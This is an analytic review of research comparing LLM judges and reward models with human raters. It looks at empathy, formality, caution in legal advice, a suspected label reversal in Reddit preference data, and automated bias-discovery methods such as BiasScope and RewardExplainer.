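A person who likes the first answer best and the third least prefers actionable steps to abstract advice, but also prefers flexibility to measurement when choosing between the first two answers. On the concreteness feature, this person's choices count against concreteness when the first answer is paired with the second, and in favour of it when the second is paired with the third. The sign of the overall result depends on which kind of pair is more common.

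Human raters also differ among themselves in whether they prefer practical steps, so the pooled human figure averages over groups with different preferences. In PRISM, which is also part of the pooled data, generic emotional support in place of actionable advice had a Δ win-rate of +7 points, while concrete, actionable suggestions had a Δ win-rate of −1 point. Reddit voters favoured anecdotes and encouragement over actionable guidance by 10 points.

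### Emotional tone and attention to feelings

Ye and colleagues concluded from their perturbation tests that judges tend to prefer content without emotional elements. This may not conflict with the finding that judges lean towards answers about emotions and empathy, because the test added a different kind of emotion.

Besides anger, they tested cheerful, sad and fearful tones, all in answers to maths and science questions. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the six judges.

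| Added tone | Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 28% | 8% |
| Sad | 64% | 6% |
| Angry | 64% | 5% |
| Fearful | 66% | 5% |

The judges penalised sadness and fear about as much as anger, and cheerfulness much less. The added emotion belongs to the supposed writer of the answer, as in one of Ye and colleagues' examples, where the writer laments the cruelty of reality while comparing two decimals. But empathy means responding to the feelings of the person who asked, and someone who asks for the dot product of two vectors has expressed none. A judge can therefore dislike a fearful answer about arithmetic and still like a calm answer that acknowledges someone's grief.

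Ye and colleagues also had no human verdicts for comparison, so people might mark down the emotional answers just as much.

Tone and empathy are also hard to separate in studies of human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) recalculated the Chatbot Arena ranking with controls for length and Markdown formatting, which changed the order of the models. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. LMArena now also controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment on five levels, from very negative to very positive.

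This separates a model's tone from its other strengths imperfectly. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis is observational, and positive answers may also be better. Sentiment also doesn't measure empathy. "I'm sorry, that sounds awful" is empathetic but might count as negative, and "Great question!" counts as positive without showing any understanding of anyone's feelings. Applying the same controls to judges' verdicts would show whether judges reward positivity more than voters do, but it wouldn't answer the question about empathy.

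### How well judges recognise empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison. It uses 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three communication experts, three language models and a varying number of crowdworkers rated the replies on 21 items from four rating schemes. The experts and the models each supplied 3,150 ratings, and the crowdworkers supplied 2,844.

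The median weighted kappa across the 21 items was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the median of its item-by-item results is 0.33.)

Like agreement with a majority vote, the judge's 0.60 is somewhat flattering, because Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts but the experts with one another. The crowdworkers had the same advantage, so the comparison between them and the judge is fairer. The medians also hide large differences between items:

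| What the raters assessed | Between experts | Judge and median expert | Crowd and median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel validated | 0.59–0.69 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Showing an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

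The judge did best on items with visible signs in the text, such as questions and suggestions. It did much worse than the experts at detecting replies that dismissed someone's emotions, which may be the most important failure to catch.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 items. They also interpreted some replies quite differently. When one supporter answered "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating them as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

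Part of the low agreement may come from crowdworkers scoring generously, which would not affect a choice between two answers. If a crowdworker adds one point to every score, kappa falls, but the same answer still scores higher. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a later study, supports the idea that lay people can tell replies apart. Its participants reliably recognised replies that met the standard criteria as more expressive of empathy.

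Agreement with experts may also be the wrong standard. For nine items, the people who had sought support rated how the replies made them feel. On six of these, crowdworkers agreed with the support-seekers more closely than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both give high scores out of politeness. If the closer match is real, though, a judge that rates like an expert could misjudge what comforts the person who asked.

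*EmplifAI* (2026), which covers Japanese dialogues about illness, found that Gemini's judgments largely matched human ratings of smaller models' replies but diverged on replies from GPT. The paper argues that this is because a judge can't properly evaluate a model as capable as itself. Alternatively, GPT's replies may have differed in subtler ways, on which any two raters would agree less.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) asked judges which of two replies to a patient was more empathetic. The judges were more consistent with human ratings when they could rate both replies as equally empathetic. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't allow ties, so some of the verdicts behind their empathy result may come from pairs where a judge had almost no preference.

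### Recognising empathy and rewarding it

Kumar and colleagues asked how empathetic a reply was, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked which of two answers was better. A judge could identify empathy perfectly and still give it no weight when choosing between answers, or it could reward anything that superficially resembles empathy.

A gap in preferences can therefore arise in two ways. Suppose a rater's log-odds of choosing the more empathetic answer equal a weight $w$ times the difference in empathy $d$ that the rater perceives:

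$$P(\text{more empathetic answer wins}) = \sigma(w\,d)$$

Suppose a judge scores two answers two points apart on empathy and a person scores them one point apart, perhaps because the person gives nearly every reply a high score. If both give empathy a weight of 0.1, the more empathetic answer wins 55% of the time with the judge and 52.5% with the person. The percentages are the same if both score the answers one point apart but the judge's weight is 0.2. Preference data alone therefore can't show whether the judge is more discerning about empathy or gives it more weight.

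In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), LLM judges and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies in the same 1,000 conversations on seven attributes, including empathy (warmth, validation and concern) and understanding (whether the reply accurately reflects the person's emotional state). If raters also chose an overall winner, researchers could use these separate ratings to estimate how much weight each rater gives to the empathy they perceive.

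### What a controlled test would vary

To find out which trait judges favour, researchers would have to change the traits one at a time and show the same pairs to judges and people. For a user who has been passed over for promotion and wants advice, the versions might look like this:

| Trait | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the user's feelings | "Being passed over after four years hurts." | "Many firms review promotions once a year." |
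| Emotion expressed by the writer | "I'm furious about this!" | "Here is my view of this." |
| Actionable steps | "Ask your manager which criteria you missed." | "Think about what success means to you." |
| Flexibility | "Change the order of these steps to suit you." | "Follow these steps in the order given." |
| Spirituality | "Prayer may help you accept the decision." | "A long walk may help you accept the decision." |

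The rest of the answer would stay the same, including its approximate length. The acknowledgement of feelings should also appear in answers to questions that express no distress. A judge that rewards it there is responding to the wording, since the user has shown no feelings to acknowledge.

As with refusals, the human raters should include people who asked about a problem of their own. Model judges and human raters should both be allowed to declare a tie, and should rate each answer's empathy separately from choosing a winner.

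Such a test would need to be fairly large, because a seven-point gap in Δ win-rate is only about 3.5 points in how often an answer wins. For each trait, researchers would need about 3,200 independent choices from people and as many from a judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if isolating a trait revealed a larger effect.

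## Formality, detail and caution in academic and legal advice

Most gaps between judges and human raters on chatbot answers are only a few points, but Wedgwood and colleagues found larger ones in a second experiment, on advice people wrote on Reddit. They used 10,418 pairs of comments from the askacademia and legaladvice parts of SHP-2, which come from forums about academic life and legal problems. The human labels come from Reddit votes, and gpt-5.1 was the only judge.

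On academic questions, gpt-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while Reddit users favoured shorter and more casual ones. On legal questions, it strongly disfavoured bot comments that point to outside resources, although Reddit users appeared to rate these comments highly. It also favoured steps such as lawsuits and surveillance technology less than Reddit users did.

However, gpt-5.1 agreed with the Reddit labels on only about 30% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because the human labels were reversed. That error would change the experiment's findings about Reddit users, but not its findings about the judge's own preferences.

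### Formality, length and detail

Formal comments are often longer and more detailed than casual ones, so a judge that favors only one of these traits can appear to favor all three. Many of the askacademia features reflected wordiness and formality.

The Δ win-rate controls for length, but it assumes that every extra word has the same effect on the log-odds of winning. Suppose formality has no effect on a judge's choices, and the judge picks the longer comment 70% of the time, whether the difference is 50 words or 500. Half of the pairs differ by 50 words, and the formal comment is longer in 80% of them. The other half differ by 500 words, and the formal comment is longer in 50% of them. The regression then gives formality a Δ win-rate of about +11 points, although its true effect is zero.

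This happens because the regression estimates the effect of each extra word mostly from pairs that differ by 500 words, where one more word matters little. It therefore underestimates how often the longer comment wins when the difference is 50 words. The formal comment is usually the longer one in these 50-word pairs, so the regression attributes the extra wins to formality.

Even a perfect control for length would not hold content fixed. "Yeah, email her first" takes four words, and "It would be advisable to contact the professor in advance" takes ten. If two comments have the same number of words, the casual one may therefore contain more advice. For a judge that favors both detail and formality, comparing the two would then understate its preference for formality.

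Adding detail and formality to the regression as separate traits would help, but formality is harder to measure. Cao and colleagues asked models which of two answers had more of a given attribute, then repeated the question with the answers swapped. Two models were both consistent across the two orders in 28% of comparisons for formality, compared with 56% for verbosity and for level of detail. When both were consistent, they agreed with each other in 90% of comparisons for formality and about 96% for the other two. A regression with all three traits tends to attribute some of the effect of the most noisily measured trait to the others.

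A perturbation test could separate the traits, but neither CALM nor JudgeBiasBench includes one for formality. The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models that presents a good and a bad answer to each prompt at three levels of style. Cao and colleagues used the pairs in which the good answer is plain and the bad one is elaborate and formatted. Their 21 judges chose the good answer 65% of the time on average. Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer chose it in 84% of pairs, but Mistral Small chose it in only 30%. A judge guessing at random would score about 50%, so Mistral Small probably chose many of the bad answers because of their elaborate style.

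These pairs vary length and formatting rather than register (how formal the wording is), and no people judged them. To test formality directly, researchers would write the same advice in a casual and a formal register, each at two levels of detail. A judge that favors formal wording should prefer the formal version at both levels. If a language model does the rewriting, someone has to check that the formal versions don't contain extra caveats. With about 600 independent choices from people and as many from the judge, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap in Δ win-rate.

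### Caution in legal advice

Wedgwood and colleagues describe gpt-5.1 as more cautious than Reddit users on legal questions. They cite two features whose Δ win-rates were about 16 points higher for the judge, or about eight more wins in 100 comparisons at equal length.

One feature describes comments that give detailed advice for the user's situation, beyond "simply telling the user to contact the police". A judge could prefer such comments for their detail rather than their caution, since calling the police is often the cautious choice and a comment that recommends only that is probably short.

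The other feature describes comments that clarify facts or explain formal legal and medical processes instead of suggesting surveillance technology or lawsuits. This fits the idea of caution better, although a lawsuit is a formal legal process too. The feature also combines several differences, and the judge's ratings may depend on only one of them. For example, it might give lower ratings to comments that suggest a hidden camera but not to those that suggest a lawsuit.

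Caution explains the result for bot comments least well. These comments refer people to an outside resource, which is a typical cautious response, yet gpt-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. A preference for comments that contain an answer to the question would explain both this result and the one about the police. Only the feature about surveillance and lawsuits gives much reason to think that caution also matters.

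The 16-point gaps are also less certain than their size suggests. If the pairs divide evenly between the two forums and each feature is active in one pair out of eight, each feature covers about 650 pairs. With agreement at 30%, a rough calculation gives each gap a standard error of six or seven points, which would put the gaps about two and a half standard errors from zero. The two features are also examples from a longer list, which adds to the uncertainty.

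If the judge discourages self-help more than voters do, it may be right to. Secret recording is illegal in some places, and a lawsuit can cost more than it recovers. Voters don't bear the consequences of the advice. Stanford, whose researchers built SHP, warns that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one. Lawyers' ratings of the same comments would be a better test of whether the judge is too cautious.

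### Agreement below chance

Random guessing can't explain gpt-5.1's 30% agreement with the labels. On 10,418 pairs, a judge that guessed would almost certainly agree with them between 48% and 52% of the time. The model picked the comment with the losing label about 70% of the time, so reversing every verdict would produce 70% agreement, about the same as on the chatbot data. Wedgwood and colleagues, who presented the paper at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, point out that low agreement makes large gaps more common, but they don't explain why agreement is so low.

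Other judges have done better on Reddit comments. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges on 1,000 pairs from SHP, and the judges agreed with the labels 58.1% of the time on average. A model with 0.8 billion parameters had the lowest agreement, at 46.8%, and all the others were between 54% and 62%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the pairs came from SHP as a whole and were screened with another judge, but a drop to 30% for a much stronger model still needs an explanation.

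In SHP and SHP-2, a label of 1 means users preferred the first comment, A. In Wedgwood and colleagues' formula, a label of 1 means "response 1" beat "response 0", and one of their prompts presents response 0 as text A. If they copied the SHP labels without converting them, every human preference would be reversed, and 70% agreement would appear as 30%. The paper doesn't show that this happened, and agreement on the three chatbot datasets gives no sign of a similar problem.

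Reversed labels would fit the chatbot results, but 70% would be surprisingly high for Reddit, more than eight points above the best judge in Cao and colleagues' study. Stanford reports that models trained on SHP predict its labels with 72 to 73% accuracy overall and 65 to 80% on individual subreddits. An untrained judge could reach 70% if these two forums are among the easier ones.

Early comments tend to get more votes because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair of comments only when the later one has the higher score, since greater visibility can't explain its lead. As a result, the first comment under a post can never be the preferred one.

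This makes the result about bots suspicious. Automated comments often appear soon after a post. A bot that always commented first would lose every pair in SHP, however many upvotes it received, so reversing the labels would make Reddit users appear to prefer it every time. The reported human preference for bot comments is therefore easier to explain if the labels are reversed.

It is not proof, because some bots comment only when a user calls them, and they could win pairs in the ordinary way. SHP also excludes comments by moderators, so any bots in the data must have used non-moderator accounts. Stanford's documentation also contradicts itself about which comment came first. One passage says the preferred comment was written no later than the other, which would let early bots win without any coding mistake. But the explanation of the method and the definition of the time field both say it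 came later, and it did in an example pair from SHP-2.

Reddit users may reward jokes that a judge considers unhelpful, but this effect is too small to explain agreement as low as 30%. Movva and colleagues found that a witty one-liner in place of advice had a Δ win-rate of +3 points on Reddit and appeared in 11% of pairs. At equal length, a judge that always rejected the joke would still agree with voters on 48.5% of those pairs. One trait could bring agreement down to 30% only if it had a Δ win-rate of 40 points and differed between the comments in every pair. Many smaller differences could have the same effect together, but only if the judge's preferences were nearly the opposite of the voters'.

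People are also more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score. A one-point lead counts as a preference, just as a lead of several hundred points does. Both problems make the labels noisier, and noise moves agreement toward 50% rather than below it.

The paper codes missing or invalid labels as −1. If the calculation counted missing verdicts as disagreements, it would understate agreement. But if gpt-5.1 agreed with the labels on 58% of the pairs it judged, nearly half of its verdicts would have to be missing to bring overall agreement down to 30%.

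Wrong label coding seems the most likely of these causes, because it explains both the agreement figure and the result about bots. This would be easy to check, because SHP-2 includes each comment's score, and the comment labeled as preferred should always have the higher one.

### What would change if the labels were reversed

Reversing the human labels changes the sign of every human Δ win-rate and leaves the judge's figures alone. If $g$ is the judge's Δ win-rate and $h$ is the published human one, the gap changes from $g - h$ to $g + h$. A published gap of 16 points could therefore stay the same, disappear or change direction, as these invented values show:

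| Judge | Reddit users, published labels | Gap | Reddit users, reversed labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +16 | 0 | +16 | 0 | +16 |
| +8 | −8 | +16 | +8 | 0 |
| +3 | −13 | +16 | +13 | −10 |

If the human labels were reversed, the findings that gpt-5.1 favours long, formal academic advice and disfavours bot comments would stand, because they don't depend on those labels. The claim that Reddit users prefer concise, casual advice would reverse, so the judge and the users would lean the same way on formality. The results would also show that Reddit users dislike the bot comments. All of this assumes that the judge's verdicts were coded correctly, which is likely if Wedgwood and colleagues processed them the same way as they did for the chatbot data.

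If the 30% figure is correct, gpt-5.1 would disagree with Reddit users on most pairs, and its preferences on individual features, such as formality, would be part of that broader disagreement. Reversing its verdicts would then predict which advice these forums reward more accurately than using them as given.

### Formality among other raters

Movva and colleagues found separate evidence that Reddit users like informal writing. In their Reddit data, which also came from SHP, informal language or slang had a Δ win-rate of +7 points, and definitive, unqualified answers had a similar effect, at +8 points. They define a label of 1 as a preference for the first answer, as SHP does, so they didn't need to convert it. These results make Wedgwood and colleagues' claim about casual comments more plausible, but they don't show what askacademia users in particular prefer.

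PRISM's participants had the opposite preference. A neutral, formal tone that avoids inflammatory or partisan language had a Δ win-rate of +9 points.

The subject may explain part of this difference. PRISM's participants often discussed values and controversial topics, where casual wording can seem dismissive. The PRISM feature also combines formality with neutrality, so people may have liked the neutrality more than the formal wording. On Reddit, casual wording may suggest that the commenter has personal experience.

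The LMArena voters who liked an informal tone were also rating chatbot answers, so the contrast between people's comments and chatbot answers can't be the whole explanation. The claim that humans prefer informality is therefore about particular groups of raters and the questions they considered.

Preferences about length also depend on the dataset. Cao and colleagues found that choosing the wordier answer matched 79% of the AI-generated labels in Nectar, but only 27% of the reference labels in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. A judge that favours long answers would therefore look well aligned when tested on Nectar but badly biased on PPE Best-of-K.

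The most relevant raters of academic and legal advice are people who need it or have the expertise to give it. Reddit voters include some of both, but Stanford cautions that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. Their votes are weak evidence of how formal an answer should be for a student or tenant outside those countries.

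## Biases proposed and tested by language models

People listing biases can only include those they think of, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to miss rare traits. Some researchers instead have a language model propose biases and then test each one by rewriting texts. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven small open-weight judges and reported between 14 and 48 biases in each. Rewriting can provide causal evidence, which the SAE studies lack. But *BiasScope* compares judges with an answer key, not with people's preferences.

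### How BiasScope works

The method needs a judge to study, a stronger "teacher" model (usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and two sets of answer pairs. It looks for the judge's biases using RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with the better answer labeled. It then tests those biases on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer.

1. Start a library with seven known biases: length, position, authority, sentiment, well-known model names, overlooked fallacies, and labels that present an answer as a revision.
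2. For each RewardBench pair, pick a bias from the library at random. The teacher rewrites the worse answer to display it but keeps the answer's conclusion.
3. The judge chooses an answer and gives its reasons. Keep the pairs where it chooses the worse one.
4. Ask the judge to explain these mistaken choices in more depth.
5. The teacher reads each explanation and decides whether a bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
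6. The teacher merges similar candidates and drops those already in the library.
7. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answer in every JudgeBench pair. If the judge makes more errors than on the original pairs, add the candidate to the library.
8. Repeat from step 2 with the larger library, for up to four rounds in total.

Across the seven judges, the accepted biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points. This average excludes candidates that did not raise the error rate, so it overstates the effect of a typical candidate.

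The number of biases found in a judge is a poor measure of how biased it is, because the number also depends on the search. The count for Llama-3.1-8B was 29, 19 or 9, depending on which model was the teacher. In a single round on another dataset, BiasScope found 12 biases in Mistral-7B with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it.

Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion model and 19 in the 14-billion model, and conclude that stronger judges are more stable. However, the accepted biases raised the largest model's error rate by 10.1 percentage points, more than twice the increase for either smaller model. The smallest model's error rate was 48.6% to begin with, which is close to guessing.

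### What the acceptance rule lets through

BiasScope accepts a candidate bias if it raises the error rate at all. For Qwen3-8B, it accepted "moral licensing", a supposed tendency to excuse harmful advice that comes with an ethical warning. The error rate was 37.1% with this bias and 36.7% without it, a difference of two or three pairs. Even if three verdicts became wrong and none became right, chance alone would produce a change that one-sided a quarter of the time. The error rate on the unaltered pairs also varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, so the same result would have failed the test in the third round.

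A rewrite that has no real effect can still change some close verdicts. If these changes are as likely to correct errors as to create them, the error rate will rise about half of the time, so BiasScope will accept about half of all candidates that have no real effect.

BiasScope will accept even more candidate biases if rewriting makes the judge noisier, because random reversals move the error rate toward 50%. Suppose a judge is wrong on 37% of the 620 pairs and a rewrite reverses each verdict with 10% probability. On average, about 39 correct verdicts become wrong and 23 wrong ones become correct, which raises the error rate by 2.6 points. BiasScope would accept this candidate about 98% of the time, even though the judge has no preference for the trait.

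Chance probably doesn't explain most of the published biases. Of the 14 that BiasScope accepted for Qwen3-8B, 12 raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 percentage points. If a rewrite changes a fifth of the verdicts, the standard error of each increase is about 1.8 points, so most of these increases would pass an ordinary significance test.

The bigger problem is that the named trait may not have caused the increase. The teacher is much larger than the judges, and its instructions allow small edits for clarity and persuasiveness, so almost any rewrite could make a wrong answer more convincing. Lai and colleagues did not include a placebo rewrite, made by the teacher under the same instructions but without a bias to display, which could have measured this effect.

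The list of biases for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes one toward complex explanations and another toward simple ones. The judge might prefer each in different situations, but the pair also gives some reason to suspect that rewriting generally makes answers more persuasive, which would make both appear to be biases.

Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. Rewriting rarely corrected a wrong answer, since the share of pairs whose two answers matched rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. They also tested whether extra length was responsible by cutting the rewritten RewardBench answers to about their original length.

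| Judge | Error rate, original answers | Rewritten | Rewritten, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length is not the main cause, because the error rate stayed above its original level after the answers were cut short. But cutting the answers removed 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral. Part of that drop may have occurred because an answer without its ending is less convincing, but the test still does not rule out length as the main cause.

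Some of the accepted biases are not preferences. "Numerical bias", for example, is a tendency to make calculation errors, which Zhou and colleagues would classify as a judgment error.

In another experiment, Lai and colleagues replaced the seven starting biases with five social ones, such as gender and racial stereotypes. The new biases that BiasScope found were almost never social, and the researchers suggest that social biases have little effect on judges. The evidence for this is weak, because BiasScope drops candidates that resemble a bias already in its library.

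### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They took ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and made ten versions of each JudgeBench pair, one for each bias. From these 6,200 items, they kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer in both orders, then removed 163 whose two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

| Judge | Error rate, JudgeBench | Error rate, JudgeBench-Pro |
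|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The error rate rose by an average of 25.9 points, and three of the five judges did worse than guessing. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

The added biases may not have caused the whole increase. Qwen3-32B probably failed some items because the original pair was already hard, and such a pair can appear in JudgeBench-Pro up to ten times. Other judges would find these pairs hard too, even without the added biases. To isolate the effect of the biases, researchers would need to test each judge on the original versions of the same 1,178 items. Lai and colleagues conclude that biases found in a small model also affect large ones, which is plausible but needs this comparison.

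### Testing proposed biases in decisions about applicants

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used much stricter tests, but it studied decisions about applicants, not judgments of answers. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. The researchers looked for factors that changed these decisions without appearing in the reasons the models gave.

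For each task, a language model read 30 applications without seeing any decisions and proposed concepts that might affect them. It also wrote instructions for adding each concept to an application and for removing it. Another model discarded 42% of the concepts because the edits also changed something else. The model under study then made decisions on both versions of up to 2,500 applications.

Arcuschin and colleagues compared the two sets of decisions with McNemar's test, which can be written as:

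$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of applications accepted only with the concept, and $c$ is the number accepted only without it. Applications that received the same decision both times don't count. The researchers also required stronger evidence when they tested more concepts, to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%.

Formal writing raised the loan approval rate by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. Signs of English proficiency raised it by 3.5 and 4.8 points for the same two models and by 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In interview decisions, QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. The method also found gender and ethnicity effects, which earlier researchers had identified by hand.

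To see how many biases the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to plant 40 hidden biases in Gemma 3 27B. The method detected 85% of them and always got the direction right. Lai and colleagues did not run a comparable check on BiasScope.

A model that prefers formal loan applications doesn't necessarily prefer formal answers. It might treat careful writing as a sign of a reliable borrower, a reason that doesn't apply when it compares two pieces of advice. The result also comes from two models in one family, with no human loan officers for comparison.

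Researchers could use the same kind of test on judges by editing answers instead of applications, but they would need to drop one of its filters. Arcuschin and colleagues exclude a concept if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the decisions that changed. A judge that often cites formal wording as a reason can still favour it more than people do, and the filter would exclude that difference from the results.

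### Explaining the scores of reward models

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Each explanation names a trait. To test it, a rewriting model adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers then trained the explainer to produce more explanations that pass both tests.

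In one example, a reward model scored two wrong solutions to an equation and gave the higher score to the one that showed its steps. Adding steps to the other solution raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The steps led to a wrong answer, so the model was evidently rewarding the appearance of working.

For each of three reward models, 41% to 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. As in BiasScope, a change of any size in the expected direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both.

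To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then combined the remaining explanations into six mechanisms:

- padding an answer with words that add little
- using polished, formal or technical language
- restating the user's situation
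- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

For example, polished language turns "You can expect around 70% accuracy" into "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

The human labels help exclude traits that lead the reward model to the same choices as people. But they act only as a filter, and He and colleagues did not measure how much people value each trait. If the reward model disagreed with the labels on 30% of the 50 pairs, all six mechanisms would come from 15 pairs. In many of the other 35, people might also have chosen the more polished answer.

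The labels on the 50 pairs may not come from humans. He et al. don't say where they got the pairs, and UltraFeedback, their main dataset for training the explainer, has AI labels. If the pairs came from UltraFeedback, the filter selected cases where two models disagreed.

The mechanisms were still useful for training. He and colleagues added them to worse answers and trained RM-Mistral-7B to prefer the better ones. This raised the model's score on JudgeBiasBench from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For a stronger Skywork reward model, the method had almost no advantage over ordinary data (76.6% versus 76.4%).

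Language models can also find biases that few people would think to list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a model repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

| | SAE discovery | BiasScope | Biases in the Blind Spot | RewardExplainer |
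|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Differences between existing answers | A judge's mistakes and its explanations of them | Applications, without the decisions | Pairs scored by a reward model |
| Standard of error | None | Labels for the correct answer | None | Disagreement with labels described as human |
| Type of evidence | Correlational | Causal for the rewrite as a whole, with no placebo | Causal if the edit changes only the concept, with significance tests | Causal for the edit as a whole, but any change in score counts |
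| Comparison with humans | Yes, on the same pairs | No | No | Only to select pairs |
| Main cost | Two embeddings and one verdict per pair | 620 rewrites and verdicts per candidate, plus the search | Up to 5,000 decisions per concept, plus the edits | Thousands of rewrites and several GPU-hours |
| What it misses | Rare traits and those the embeddings don't capture | Preferences that don't lead to mistakes | Concepts that nobody proposes or that the model openly cites | Traits that a small edit can't add or remove |

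Of these methods, only SAE discovery has been used to measure how judges differ from people. Wedgwood and colleagues did this by comparing judges' choices with human labels on the same pairs. The other methods show what changes a model's decision or score, but people might respond to those changes in the same way.

BiasScope is also poorly suited to differences of taste, because it finds biases through judges' mistakes, and a judge can't make a mistake when neither answer is better. Where one answer is labelled as better, the label determines which biases can appear. Several of BiasScope's entries describe judges that prefer detailed help to safer, more cautious advice. BiasScope counts this choice as an error because the label favours the cautious answer. The studies that found judges lenient toward refusals instead compare judges with users, who often prefer the detailed answer. This difference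 could explain why the results seem to conflict, since a judge that falls between the two standards would appear too permissive by BiasScope's labels and too cautious by users' preferences.

The methods suit different stages because their costs differ. Once researchers have verdicts on a set of pairs, they can use an SAE to examine 32 features at little extra cost. BiasScope needs a new set of rewrites and verdicts for every candidate bias. Lai and colleagues used small open-weight judges because running the full search on commercial models was too expensive.

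### Combining the methods: formality as an example

Arcuschin and colleagues' method accepts concepts from other sources, so researchers could use it to test traits found by an SAE. A language model could add candidates too rare for the SAE to find. The figures below are invented to show how this would work for formality.

A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary answer pairs produces a feature described as "formal rather than casual wording". Its Δ win-rate is +14 points for the judge and +2 for human raters. The 12-point gap is a reason to investigate formality, but formality may not be the cause, because formal answers may also be more detailed or come from particular models.

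To test whether formality affects judgments, researchers take 1,000 new pairs of answers and choose one answer from each pair at random. A language model writes two versions of that answer, a formal rewrite and a placebo that changes some wording but not the level of formality. Both have the same content and about the same length. The judge compares the original and each rewrite with the other answer in the pair. People make the same comparisons, with a different person for each one.

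| Version of the answer | Chosen by the judge | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% |
| Placebo rewrite | 53% | 53% |
| Formal rewrite | 57% | 51% |

Formality helps an answer by four points with the judge. Comparing the formal rewrite with the original, as BiasScope does, would give seven points, because it would include the three that come from rewriting itself. If the judge chose only the formal version on 90 pairs and only the placebo rewrite on 50, McNemar's test gives $z = 40/\sqrt{140} = 3.4$, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

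With people, formality lowers the share by two points, so the gap between the judge and human raters is six points, or roughly 12 in Δ win-rate. The standard error is about 2.5 points, mostly because of the human choices, so the researchers should repeat the test with more people before relying on the result.

A new entry on a list of biases needs a precise definition, because related labels cover different things. BiasScope's "formality bias" includes sophisticated language, and RewardExplainer's "polished prestige style" includes technical language. A narrower definition would cover only the level of formality.

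The entry should also include the tested rewrites, the human result and a description of the participants. Without the human result, later users would probably assume that formality should have no effect, but the participants slightly preferred less formal answers. The test should add formality to better and worse answers separately, so that it also detects judges that have learned to penalise formality. Results for academic advice and casual conversation should be kept separate, since people may want different styles in each.

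Researchers should repeat the test whenever the judge or its instructions change. They need some unpublished test items, because developers may train new judges on the public ones. They should also track how often answers on the leaderboard differ in formality.

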